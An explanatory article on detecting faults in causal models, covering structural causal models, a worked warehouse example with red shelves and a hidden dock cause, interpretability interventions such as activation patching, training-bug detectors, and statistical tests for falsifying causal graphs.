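# Automatic detection of faults in a model's causal structure

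## What a fault in a model's causal structure is

A causal fault is a place where a model's causal structure differs from what it should match. The model may be a statistician's handful of equations or a neural network with billions of weights trained on data. Either can predict well and still be wrong about what causes what, and a neural network can also reach right answers through the wrong internal computation. Automatic detection is the attempt to find these faults without a person looking for them.

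Causal faults matter most when somebody acts on the model. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) gives the example of a hospital triage system that learns from outcomes alone that patients transferred from rural areas have a poor prognosis. The prediction is correct, but the causes are the delay in the transfer and how ill the patients are when they arrive. The system ends up giving rural transfers a lower priority, which addresses neither cause.

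### Causal models and interventions

A causal structure is usually stated formally as a structural causal model, which goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it by four parts: background variables whose values come from outside the model, variables that the model accounts for, a function for each variable it accounts for, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function, written v ← f(pa, u), computes a variable v from its direct causes, or parents (pa), and a background or noise term (u). The arrow replaces an equals sign because the dependence runs one way.

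The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses equations to describe a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if somebody presses the igniter. If the meat is on the grill, it cooks according to the flame. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the grill's causal graph, which shows which variables depend on which but not, as the equations do, how they depend on each other.

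An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the equations, this means replacing the line for that variable with a constant and leaving every other line alone. Suppose the knob is at high and the meat is coming out well done. If somebody then fixes the flame at low by some means other than the gas, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays where it was, because effects travel only forward along the arrows.

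Pearl's notation for this is do(X = x). P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x happened to occur, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when something forces x to occur. Randomised trials estimate the second quantity, because a coin flip decides who takes the drug instead of education, insurance and whatever else normally affects it. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish three layers of causal question, which they match to seeing, doing and imagining. Examples of the three, in order, are what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease, whether an aspirin will cure a headache, and whether the aspirin cured the last one.

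An observed association most often differs from the effect of an intervention because of a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give the example of students who spend the least time on problem sets and tend to get the highest grades. Aptitude plausibly explains both, so the pattern is not a reason for struggling students to work less. More records of the same kind would not settle whether working less raises grades. That requires either outside knowledge about which causal models are plausible or a different kind of data, such as the results of an experiment.

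An arrow stands for a direct cause, and "direct" is relative to the variables in the model. If a busy road causes noise and noise causes poor sleep, a model that contains only the road and sleep can correctly include an arrow from the road to sleep. Leaving out an intermediate step is therefore not a causal fault in itself, but leaving out a common cause usually is if the model then includes an arrow between its effects to account for their correlation.

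Structural causal models also have limits. Lange and Kording point out that people apply causal knowledge about cups to bowls because the objects have similar properties, and that such analogies are at best awkward to express in structural causal models. They count any formalism that distinguishes intervention from passive observation as causal, and the definition of a causal fault needs only that distinction.

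### A warehouse with red shelves

In a second example from Chang and Geng's paper, a robot stacks shelves. Its failures correlate with red shelves, so a system that learns only from outcomes learns the rule "avoid red shelves", although the true cause is floor vibration near a conveyor belt. A variant with invented numbers and a busy loading dock as the hidden cause is simple enough to work out by hand.

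The dock is busy half the time. Packages go on red shelves with probability 0.9 when the dock is busy and 0.1 when it is quiet. They fall with probability 0.7 when the dock is busy and 0.1 when it is quiet, whatever shelf they are on. The true graph therefore has an arrow from dock to shelf colour and one from dock to falls, but none between shelf colour and falls.

Somebody who records only shelves and falls sees the following. Half of all packages are on red shelves, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Of those, nine in ten arrived while the dock was busy, since 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. Hence

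P(fall | red) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64.

For the other shelves the proportions of busy and quiet swap places:

P(fall | not red) = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16.

Packages on red shelves fall four times as often. Now let the robot put every package on a red shelf regardless of the dock. The equation for shelf colour is gone, the dock is still busy half the time, and

P(fall | do(red)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40.

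The same sum gives 0.40 for do(not red), so shelf colour has no effect whatever.

Another model has only one arrow, from red shelves to falls. It puts half the packages on red shelves and gives a fall probability of 0.64 on red shelves and 0.16 elsewhere. It exactly reproduces the share of packages in the data for each of the four combinations of shelf and outcome.

| Quantity | True structure | Model with "red causes falls" |
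|---|---|---|
| P(fall given red) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| P(fall given not red) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| P(fall given do(red)) | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| P(fall given do(not red)) | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Two causal models that predict the same passive data but differ under some intervention are observationally equivalent. The two models here are equivalent in this sense as long as nobody records the state of the dock. A manager who trusts the wrong one and removes the red shelves will expect falls to decrease to 160 per thousand packages, but they will stay at 400. Chang and Geng use the term "spurious success" for a correct outcome that an agent reaches with an incorrect causal model. Until somebody moves a shelf, all of the wrong model's successes are spurious and it has no failures.

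### Reading and changing a neural network

The single-arrow model is easy to inspect because somebody wrote down its causal structure, but a neural network contains no such description. It consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies them by weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. Training sets the weights, using a procedure called backpropagation to compute how a small change in each weight would change the error. The network's activations are the values of its units for a particular input.

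This computation is itself a causal graph. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat every component as a node that lies between input and output. In one respect a network is then much easier to study than a warehouse, because a researcher can record every variable in it and set any of them to any value. To measure how much an internal component z matters, the researcher runs the network on an input x, notes some measure m of the output, runs it again with z forced to another value, and subtracts:

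IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here z₁ is the value z takes on its own, and z₂ is the value the researcher sets. The difference is the indirect effect.

The hard part is choosing z. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons are poor candidates because a neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. One reason may be superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. Researchers therefore look for features, meaning directions or units that stand for something recognisable, such as a texture or a part of speech. They often use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as correlational.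 A feature may match a concept without affecting the output, so researchers need an intervention to show whether it has an effect.

The same caution applies to probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment could recover the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond represents the word.

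Interventions test whether a network uses a component to produce its output. In the crudest one, ablation, the researcher switches a component off and sees what breaks. Activation patching is more precise. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". The researcher runs the network on the French prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the German prompt, and it produces "Berlin". The researcher then runs the German prompt again, replacing one component's activation with the stored French one. If the output changes to "Paris", that component carries information that helps to determine the answer. Repeating this over many components identifies a circuit, the part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour. One well-known circuit continues repeated text. Given "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", it finds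 the earlier "cat" and raises the probability of the word that followed it, "sat".

### Three kinds of causal fault

With these tools in hand, "a wrong causal structure" can mean three things, depending on what somebody compares with what.

A learned world model has a fault when the system represents a cause-and-effect relation that does not hold in the world, or misses one that does. The warehouse model with its arrow from red shelves to falls is an example. Millière and Buckner list three conditions that philosophers commonly set for saying that a neural network represents something: the activation pattern carries information about the thing, it influences behaviour in a way that bears on the task, and it can misrepresent the thing. A probe tests only the first condition, so finding "red shelf" next to "fall" somewhere in the activations does not yet show that the network has the relation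 wrong.

A model has a fault in its causal structure when it computes its output in a different way from the one intended. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model refuses a user's request because of a concept of toxicity or because of something that tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Both might produce the same refusals on a given set of test requests. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A rule like this, which works on the training data through a correlation that fails elsewhere, is called a shortcut.

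The third kind, a fault in the explanation, is a mismatch between an interpreter's causal account of the network and what the network does. The interpreter may be a person or a program. Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions, and they treat the descriptions as hypotheses throughout. An explanation fault is a false hypothesis that slipped through the testing, or that never had any. (Researchers have a formal theory, causal abstraction, of when a simple account is true of a complicated network.)

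Each kind can occur without the other two. For example, a warehouse's engineers are convinced that red shelves cause falls, so they specify a network that estimates the effect of a shelf change from shelf colour. Training produces that network, and an analyst who patches the colour feature correctly reports how it works. The mechanism is as intended and the explanation is true, but the network's estimate for do(red) is 0.64, while the true value is 0.40.

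Now suppose that another network models the warehouse correctly. Its internal record of the dock drives its forecasts, and a forced change of shelf colour does not affect them. When asked in words whether moving a package off a red shelf would make it safer, the network correctly answers no, but only because nearly every training question with that wording had that answer. Its knowledge of the dock plays no part. If the analyst describes this accurately, the only fault is in the mechanism.

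An explanation fault can occur on its own. For example, a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, with a strategy that uses Fourier transforms. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. An analyst could easily have assumed that the network used simple carries, as people might. That explanation would have been false, even though the network gave the right sums and had no beliefs about the world that could be wrong.

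In the same case, whether the Fourier method is a fault depends on what the designers intended. It is surprising but not a fault if they wanted only correct sums, but if they had specified carrying, the same network with the same weights would have a faulty mechanism. A single defect can also involve more than one kind of fault. A network that forecasts falls from shelf colour, when its specification called for dock traffic, has a faulty mechanism. If it also makes the same forecasts when the shelves are changed deliberately, its world model is faulty too.

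The kinds of fault also differ in what a checker can compare against. An explanation can be compared with the network itself, which is fully available and which researchers can intervene on at will. Checking for world-model faults requires evidence from outside the network, often eventually from an experiment. Checking for mechanism faults requires a statement of the intended computation, which nobody has given for most of what large networks do.

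### Prediction errors, changed data and bugs in training

A prediction error is a wrong output, and whether a model makes prediction errors is poor evidence of whether it has a causal fault. Suppose a system is given only the shelf colour and must predict whether each package will fall. The best prediction is "fall" for red shelves, which is wrong 36% of the time, and "no fall" for other shelves, which is wrong 16% of the time, for an average of 26%. The model with the true structure and the model with the false arrow both make exactly these predictions, so they are wrong about the same packages.

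A causal fault is a property of the model, so it differs from a change in the world that alters the data. Suppose trade picks up and the dock is busy 80% of the time. The fall rate rises from 0.64 to about 0.68 on red shelves and from 0.16 to about 0.28 on the others. The false-arrow model's fall rates no longer match the data, although the shelves and the way packages fall haven't changed. The true model needs only a new number for how often the dock is busy. A shift in the data can therefore expose a causal fault, but it can also make a model with the right arrows inaccurate. If the company lays a better floor and fewer packages fall in busy periods, the true model's arrows are all still right, but its fall rate of 0.7 for those periods is out of date.

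Software engineers also use the word "fault" for bugs in the programs that train deep learning models, and have built automatic detectors for them. Humbatova and colleagues (2019) classified faults that occur in practice in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), they used 1,059 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues and interviews with 20 developers, and identified 92 types of fault.

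One of the detectors, *DeepDiagnosis* (Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues, 2021), monitors weights, gradients and other values while a network trains. It checks for eight symptoms: dead nodes, saturated activations, exploding tensors, accuracy that does not rise, loss that does not fall, weights that do not change, exploding gradients and vanishing gradients. The checks are simple numerical rules. For example, a layer counts as dead if more than 70% of its units are inactive, and a gradient counts as vanishing if its average size drops below 0.0000001. A fixed set of rules then maps the symptom to a likely cause, such as a learning rate that is too low or an unsuitable activation function.

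In the warehouse, a network can learn the link between red shelves and falls without showing any of the eight symptoms. Its loss can decrease smoothly to the lowest value that shelf colour allows. A bug in the program, in turn, need not cause a causal fault; a learning rate slightly below the best value may just waste a few hours. A bug does cause a causal fault when it stops the network from learning a causal relation that the data contain. But a tool like DeepDiagnosis checks whether training is working, and training can work very well on data that support the wrong causal conclusion.

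### Detection, localisation, repair, and what "automated" can mean

Detection establishes that a fault exists, localisation finds where it is, and repair changes the model so that it is gone. Work on training bugs shows how far apart these can lie. Wardat and colleagues took a program from Stack Overflow whose author could not work out why its accuracy was bad. The task was to sort inputs into two classes, and the network ended in a softmax function on a single output. Softmax makes a set of outputs add up to one, so with a single output it returns one every time. Four tools ran on this program:

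- UMLAUT reported no problem.
- AutoTrainer detected a symptom ("dying ReLU", units stuck at zero) but gave no location. It tried several repairs over about eight minutes, and none worked.
- DeepLocalize named the layer with the numerical error after two seconds and had no advice on what to do.
- DeepDiagnosis took 35 seconds, named the same layer, and recommended changing the activation function in the next one, which was the softmax.

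The DeepDiagnosis paper uses this example to motivate its own tool, so the example does not establish how the tools rank. AutoTrainer does far better in the evaluation that *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) cites, where it identified 316 faults in 262 programs and fixed 309 of them.

In the warehouse, detection could consist of assigning shelf colours by coin flip for a month and comparing the rate of falls with the model's predictions. The rate is 0.40 on both kinds of shelf, but the model predicts 0.64 and 0.16, so the model is wrong. Localisation is nearly trivial in a model with one arrow, since the arrow from red to fall must be the faulty one. Finding out what should replace it is harder, because the coin flips do not identify the dock. In a neural network, localisation also means finding which features or weights carry the false relation. Repair would have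 to change those without damaging whatever else depends on them.

"Automated" is also a matter of degree. At one end, a person suspects the shelves, designs the coin-flip test, runs it and reads the result. With more automation, the person writes down a causal graph and a program tests it against data. A more automated program would propose the suspicious relations itself and test them, but a person would still supply the standard of correctness, which may be an experiment, a specification, a trusted data set or somebody's judgement. At the other end, a system picks the variables, gathers the evidence, decides what is wrong and fixes it without human help.

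Detectors of training bugs seem to need little human help, but they rely on a standard that people supplied once, in advance. DRLinter applies 11 rules without supervision to programs that train agents by trial and error, DeepFD diagnoses programs from 20 features of their training runs, and AutoTrainer carries out repairs itself. The same standard could work for nearly every network because almost all developers want the loss to fall and the gradients to stay in range. But general rules about healthy training don't cover facts about a particular setting, such as whether red shelves make packages fall in one warehouse.

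## Testing a written-down causal graph against data

A causal fault is easiest to find when somebody has written the causal graph down, because a program can then work out what the data should look like if the graph is right and check whether they do. The graph may come from an expert or from a program that infers graphs from data. (Getting a graph out of a trained network is a separate problem.)

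### What a graph implies about passive data

A testable implication is a pattern that the data must show if the graph is right, however strong its arrows are. Most tests use conditional independences. Variables A and B are independent given C if, among cases with the same value of C, knowing A doesn't help predict B.

Whether a graph implies such an independence depends on the paths between A and B. In a chain, A → C → B, or a fork, A ← C → B, A and B are normally associated, but the association vanishes among cases with the same C. In a collider, A → C ← B, they are normally independent but become associated among cases with the same C. Suppose packages fall because the floor shakes or because somebody packed them badly, and shaking and packing are independent. Among packages that fell, the well-packed ones probably fell because of the shaking, so the two causes become associated.

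The rule for larger graphs is called d-separation. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on that path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither the collider nor any of its effects. If the set blocks every path between A and B, the graph implies that they are independent given the set.

In the warehouse, dock activity affects both shelf colour and falls, and shelf colour has no effect on falls. Suppose an engineer instead draws dock → shelf → fall. This graph implies that dock activity carries no information about falls once the shelf colour is known. But on red shelves

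P(fall | red, busy) = 0.7 and P(fall | red, quiet) = 0.1,

so passive data refute the graph and nobody has to move a shelf.

It doesn't take much data either. Of 100 packages on red shelves, about 90 arrived in busy periods, and 63 of those fell. About ten arrived in quiet periods, and one of those fell. If the 64 falls were spread over the 100 packages at random, the ten packages from quiet periods would include at most one fall about four times in 10,000. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is true. A program that rejects independence whenever the p-value is below 5% will wrongly reject a true independence 5% of the time.

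### Wrong graphs that pass

If nobody records the dock, the engineer's graph shrinks to shelf → fall, which has no testable implication because it is compatible with any association between shelf colour and falls, including none. The same is true of larger graphs in which an arrow joins every pair of variables. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) states the general condition that, without further restrictions on the equations, a graph has testable implications if at least one pair of variables has no arrow between them. Data can contradict a missing arrow, so a cautious modeller who adds arrows whenever in doubt ends up with a graph that is harder to refute.

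Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and no independence test can tell them apart. As the textbook explains, reversing arrows keeps a graph in its equivalence class as long as this neither creates nor destroys a collider whose two causes have no arrow between them. Five graphs for the warehouse show what follows, with the dock on record:

| Graph | Independence it implies | Passive data | P(fall given do(red)) |
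|---|---|---|---|
| shelf ← dock → fall (true) | shelf and fall, given dock | agree | 0.40 |
| shelf → dock → fall | shelf and fall, given dock | agree | 0.64 |
| dock → shelf → fall | dock and fall, given shelf | disagree | 0.64 |
| shelf → dock ← fall | shelf and fall, with nothing given | disagree | 0.40 |
| true graph plus shelf → fall | none | cannot disagree | 0.40 |

In the graph shelf → dock → fall, putting packages on red shelves makes the dock busy. This is absurd, but the graph passes every independence test on any amount of passive data, and it is as wrong about the effect of red shelves as the single-arrow model was. This is a small example of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, the result that passive data alone almost never determine what interventions would do.

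In the table, the graph shelf → dock ← fall fails, but it correctly implies that shelf colour has no effect on falls, even though the rest of the graph is wrong. A rejected graph can therefore still be right about the effect of interest. The complete graph in the last row is harmless here, because a program that fits it to enough data will find that the extra arrow has no strength.

Hidden variables can leave a graph with no independences to test and still restrict the data. Suppose a coin flip influences which shelf a package gets, and affects falls in no other way, while the unrecorded dock influences both shelf and fall. Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Independence*, use a constraint due to Pearl, the instrumental inequality, that applies to this case. One of its four forms is

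P(red, fall | heads) + P(red, no fall | tails) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose each package's circumstances determine whether it would fall if it were on a red shelf. Packages that end up on a red shelf and fall after heads all belong to the group that would fall there, while those that end up on a red shelf and stay put after tails all belong to the group that wouldn't. Since the coin is unrelated to a package's circumstances, the first share, taken among heads packages, and the second, taken among tails packages, can't add up to more than 1. If they are 0.7 and 0.5, the coin must affect falls by some route other than shelf color.

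Such inequalities are hard to derive for larger graphs. Rahman and colleagues, who want to trace anomalies in systems such as cloud services, instead use neural networks in place of the unknown equations and search for a causal model that has the given graph and reproduces the data. If one exists, the data satisfy every constraint the graph implies. Failing to find one is weaker evidence against the graph, because training may have missed a model that exists.

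### Tests of a whole graph

A graph with 20 variables can imply hundreds of independences, and a program that tests 100 true ones at the 5% level will wrongly reject five of them on average. Requiring a perfect match with the data therefore rejects nearly every graph. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, tried a rule of this sort as a baseline. The rule infers a graph from the data with a standard algorithm, GRaSP, and rejects the candidate if it isn't Markov equivalent to the inferred graph. On simulated data, it rejected almost every candidate, including the true graph.

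Eulig and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, test only whether a graph fits the data better than versions of it with the variable names shuffled. For each version, their program counts the implied independences that the data violate. Shuffling keeps the graph's shape but discards the knowledge used to place the variables. The null hypothesis is that the original graph fits no better than the shuffled ones, so here a rejection supports the graph. The test controls how often an uninformative graph passes for an informative one.

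The three-variable warehouse is too small for this test. A chain or fork has six labellings. The two that put the dock in the middle have no violations, and the other four each violate their one implication. Even the true graph therefore ties with a third of its shuffled versions, far above the 5% that the test would need. A larger graph is much less likely to fit well by chance, but "better than random" is still a low standard, because a graph with several false arrows can meet it.

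Orchard and colleagues test the stronger hypothesis that the graph is the true one. Their evidence is a single abnormal event, and the principle is that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. They give each value x the score

S(x) = −log P(a value at least as extreme as x),

so an event that happens once in 10,000 hours scores log 10,000, or about 9.2. There is also a conditional score, which measures how extreme a value is given the values of its direct causes. If the graph is right, then every variable except the root cause, whose own mechanism broke, was still working normally, and its conditional score should be unremarkable. More precisely, the conditional scores are then independent draws from a standard exponential distribution. This gives an exact p-value for their sum. With L variables besides the root cause and a sum of S,

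p = e^(−S) × (1 + S + S²/2! + … + S^(L−1)/(L−1)!).

Conditional distributions are hard to estimate when a variable has many causes. A simpler version uses only the ordinary scores and replaces each conditional score with the amount by which the effect's score exceeds that of its causes. This version requires a graph that has no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows, and it relies on a condition that holds approximately in most cases.

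Suppose the warehouse's graph is vibration → share of packages on red shelves → number of falls. One hour, the conveyor motor breaks. Vibration reaches a level seen once in 100,000 hours, the share on red shelves one seen once in 10 hours, and the number of falls one seen once in 10,000 hours. The share on red shelves is less extreme than its supposed cause, vibration, so its excess is zero. The number of falls is more extreme than its supposed cause, the share on red shelves, so its excess is log 10,000 − log 10 = 6.9. With two variables besides the root cause, p = e^(−6.9) × (1 + 6.9), or about 0.008. A mild rise in the share on red shelves would hardly ever cause so many falls, so the test rejects the graph.

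A variant of the test uses only the largest score and gives about 0.002 here. It works best when a graph has one large error, while summing the scores is better at detecting many moderate ones.

If nobody knows the root cause but it is safe to assume there was only one, the program can leave out each variable in turn and keep the largest p-value. It must not infer the root cause from the same abnormal event it uses for the test, or choose that event because it looked abnormal, since either would bias the result.

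The test has guaranteed power, meaning probability of rejecting a false graph, against two kinds of error. In the first, the graph gives a variable that the event affected either no causes or only causes that the event did not affect. In the second, the graph lists a variable's effects as its causes. The test may miss errors among variables that the event did not affect. It also performs poorly if outliers do not weaken as they pass along the arrows, because a reversed arrow then produces no jump in the scores.

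Orchard and colleagues simulated 20-variable systems with 1,000 normal samples and one outlier, and replaced part of each true graph with random arrows. The tests rejected fewer graphs when more of the graph was correct. On real measurements from the Causal Chambers, a set of physical devices whose workings are well understood, none of the tests rejected the established graph more often than the significance level allows.

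Another test case is PetShop, a cloud application. Engineers often use its map of which service calls which, with the arrows reversed, as a causal graph. In the permutation test, this graph did better than random in every scenario. The outlier tests rejected it more often than expected by chance, and in heavy traffic they rejected it for almost all anomalies. These results are compatible, since the map probably contains real causal information but is still not the true graph.

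### Checking a discovery program against itself

When a program has inferred the graph, the steps it took provide further evidence about whether the graph is correct. Many such programs build on the PC algorithm, which starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes the line if the two are independent conditional on some set of the others. It then orients as many of the remaining lines as it can, starting with those that form colliders. If the data meet its assumptions and every independence test gives the right result, the algorithm finds the correct equivalence class.

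In *How PC-based Methods Err*, Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025) save the results of all these tests and compare them with the finished graph. Their coherency score, in its simplest form, is the share of tests whose results agree with the graph. A score below one means some test went wrong or the data come from a system the algorithm's type of graph can't represent. On a well-known data set of car specifications, PC ran without visible conflict, but its score was 0.917.

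Incoherence can arise when causal effects cancel out. In an example from the paper, X raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through two intermediate variables. PC finds X and Y independent and removes the line between them, but its other tests lead to a graph in which the two are connected, and the score detects this contradiction.

Checking for contradictions cannot expose an error that produces none. In the chain X → Y → Z with weak links of 0.2, X and Z have a correlation of about 0.04, which a standard test at the 5% level misses about three times in four with 1,000 samples. When the test misses it, PC removes the line between X and Z and never checks whether they are independent given Y. It then concludes that X and Z both cause Y, which is consistent with every test it ran. Faltenbacher and colleagues prove that their method finds every error that can be detected from a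 single run's tests and output graph. This error cannot be detected from those alone, but a version of PC that runs extra tests would reveal it.

The score can also help distinguish chance errors from errors caused by false assumptions. If the algorithm's assumptions hold, the score approaches one as the sample grows. With hidden common causes, it often levels off below one, so a user can compute it on increasingly large subsets of the data and check whether it levels off. In practice, a plateau is hard to distinguish from slow improvement, and there is no general threshold below which a score is too low. In simulations with 10,400 random graphs, lower scores tended to occur with graphs further from the true one, but a correct graph can still get a low score.

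Faller and colleagues (2024) test what they call self-compatibility by running the whole discovery algorithm on different subsets of the variables and checking whether the resulting graphs can all be true. If the run on shelf colour and falls connects the two, but the run that includes the dock leaves shelf colour unconnected to anything, at least one of the runs is wrong. Unlike the coherency score, the method also works for algorithms that don't use independence tests. It is much slower, because discovery has to run several times and each run can take exponential time in the worst case.

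Neither check is a formal graph test with a known rate of false rejections. An algorithm can also make the same mistake on every subset, or make a mistake that fits all its other results, and consistency is then only weak evidence that its results are correct.

### Checking effects that somebody already knows

An expert who can't say what a new shelf policy would do may still know the effects of other changes. *Quantitative probing* (Grünbaum, Stern and Lang, 2023) uses this knowledge to test the model. Before the model is built, the expert writes down the expected size or sign of several effects other than the one of interest. The program then estimates these effects from the finished model and compares them with the expert's expectations. The more of these probes the estimates match, the more reason there is to trust the model's estimate of the effect of interest.

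Their example is a lawn that gets slippery when a sprinkler or the rain makes it wet. The expert expects that the sprinkler makes the lawn wetter and that a wetter lawn is more slippery. A model with the correct graph estimates these effects at 0.62 and 0.81, and the effect of the sprinkler on slipperiness at 0.52. The researchers then forced some arrows to point the wrong way. The estimated effect of wetness on slipperiness was still 0.81, but the effect of the sprinkler on wetness was zero, which contradicted the expert's expectation and showed that the model was flawed. The model also wrongly estimated the sprinkler's effect on slipperiness as zero.

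Because probes concern interventions, they can distinguish Markov equivalent graphs. Anybody who works in the warehouse knows that shelf colour doesn't affect how busy the dock is, but shelf → dock → fall implies that switching from other shelves to red ones raises the probability of a busy dock from 0.1 to 0.9. One probe therefore rules out a graph that no amount of passive data could. The comparison is automatic, but a person has to supply the correct answer.

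Grünbaum and colleagues evaluated the method on random systems of seven variables, with half of all possible effects as probes and a tolerance of 0.1. Of 2,200 runs, 814 stopped because of problems that needed manual attention. In the other 1,386, models that passed more probes were on average closer to the true graph and the true effect. But almost every model passed at least 80% of its probes, partly because many of the randomly chosen effects were truly zero, and a model gets those right unless it includes a false connection. In 15 runs, the model passed every probe but was off by at least 0.2 on the effect of interest. One of these models estimated an effect of 0.5 as zero. Probes are most informative when their effects depend on the same parts of the graph as the effect of interest.

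### Which arrow is wrong

Most of these tests can show that a graph is wrong but not which part is wrong. When data refute dock → shelf → fall, the failed implication concerns the dock and falls, which have no arrow between them in the graph. The failure is consistent with a missing arrow from dock to falls, but by itself it doesn't show that the arrow from shelf to falls is false. In graphs inferred by the PC algorithm, the mistake may be even further from the failed implication, because PC uses early results to orient later arrows. Faltenbacher and colleagues warn that a conflict in one part of the graph can make apparently clear orientations elsewhere unreliable.

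Testing each arrow separately is more specific. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) describes a tool with a different main purpose, which is to check whether a model still depends on a feature it was supposed to "unlearn", such as a loan applicant's location. The user declares which other features depend on location, such as commute length. The tool changes the location, adjusts the commute to match, and checks whether the prediction changes.

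A false arrow in the declared graph leads to false alarms. In each of two standard benchmark networks, Mazhar and Galhotra added a false arrow from the unlearned feature to an unrelated feature that the model uses. The tool then raised an alarm for 93% of the models that had completely unlearned the feature in one network and 80% in the other. Because it measures each path separately, it traced all of these alarms to the feature at the end of the false arrow.

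A likelihood-ratio test then checked the arrow itself by comparing how well the model fit the data with and without the supposed cause. It rejected every false arrow, and it rejected true arrows in 3% of checks on the correct graph. These error rates are good, but the false arrows were added at random to otherwise correct graphs, and the test had data on every variable in them.

In the warehouse, if dock activity is recorded as a cause of falls, shelf colour adds nothing to the prediction of falls, and the test correctly rejects the arrow from shelf colour to falls. If it isn't recorded, shelf colour improves the prediction a great deal and the false arrow looks well supported. Mazhar and Galhotra acknowledge that the test also can't detect a reversed arrow, because shelf colour and dock activity each help predict the other. A true arrow can also look unsupported if it is weak, so they recommend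 reviewing a rejected arrow rather than removing it automatically.

*Press ECCS to Doubt (Your Causal Graph)* (2024) presents a program that picks arrows one at a time for a person to judge right or wrong, according to how much they matter for one particular causal estimate. In a preliminary evaluation, ten judgements in the order its best algorithm chose did more than 60% better than ten in random order.

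### When the graph is not to blame

Testing a causal graph against data also relies on the measurements, the method for estimating dependence, and usually the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. A test can fail because of a problem with any of these, not only because of a fault in the graph.

Suppose we test the true warehouse graph using a dock log that is wrong for one package in ten, at random. The graph implies that shelf colour and falls are independent given the state of the dock. But among packages logged as arriving when the dock was busy, 69% of those on red shelves fall, compared with 40% of those on other shelves. The rates differ because half of these packages on other shelves actually arrived in a quiet period, compared with about one in eighty on red shelves. With enough data, any reasonable test will reject the correct graph, and an arrow-by-arrow test will support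 the false arrow from red shelves to falls.

The choice of independence test can have a similar effect. Faltenbacher and colleagues give the example of applying a test for linear relationships to nonlinear ones. They also cite a proof that no test of conditional independence can detect every kind of dependence, so each test needs some assumption about the data. With quantitative probing, the expert can also make the mistake. Grünbaum and colleagues mention an expert who states the direct effect of one variable on another when the model estimates the total effect. The model then fails the probe, although both numbers may be right.

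Other variables sometimes show whether an abnormal value is a measurement error or the result of a changed mechanism. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) considers a system in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. In one abnormal case, Y is too low for both its cause X and its effect Z. A single misreading of Y would explain both mismatches, whereas otherwise two mechanisms must have failed at once. In another case, Y doesn't fit X, but Z fits Y, so the value of Y is probably real and the way X produces Y has changed. If no effects of Y were recorded, a misreading and a changed mechanism would look the same. The method takes the graph as given, so it can't show that the graph is right.

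## Recovering what a trained system takes to cause what

Most trained systems hold no causal graph that a program could test, so somebody has to work out from their behaviour what they take to cause what. One exception is the agent in Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, which keeps explicit causal graphs and revises them through its own interventions, for example when it pushes a door that doesn't open because it is locked.

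An implicit world model is information about how the world works that a system's behaviour encodes, although nobody wrote it down. Good predictions don't show that a system has one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simplified Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A useful test therefore has to use questions for which a right model and a wrong one would give different answers, such as questions about interventions.

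### Reading a belief off a bet

Suppose we cannot inspect the model of an agent that works in the warehouse. We offer it a choice between a sure payment of p and a ticket that pays 1 if the next package falls, and explain that the package will go on a red shelf however busy the dock is. A risk-neutral agent, which maximises its expected payment, values the ticket at the probability of a fall. As p rises, it switches from the ticket to the payment at 0.64 if it holds the faulty model, in which red shelves cause falls, and at 0.40 if it holds the true model.

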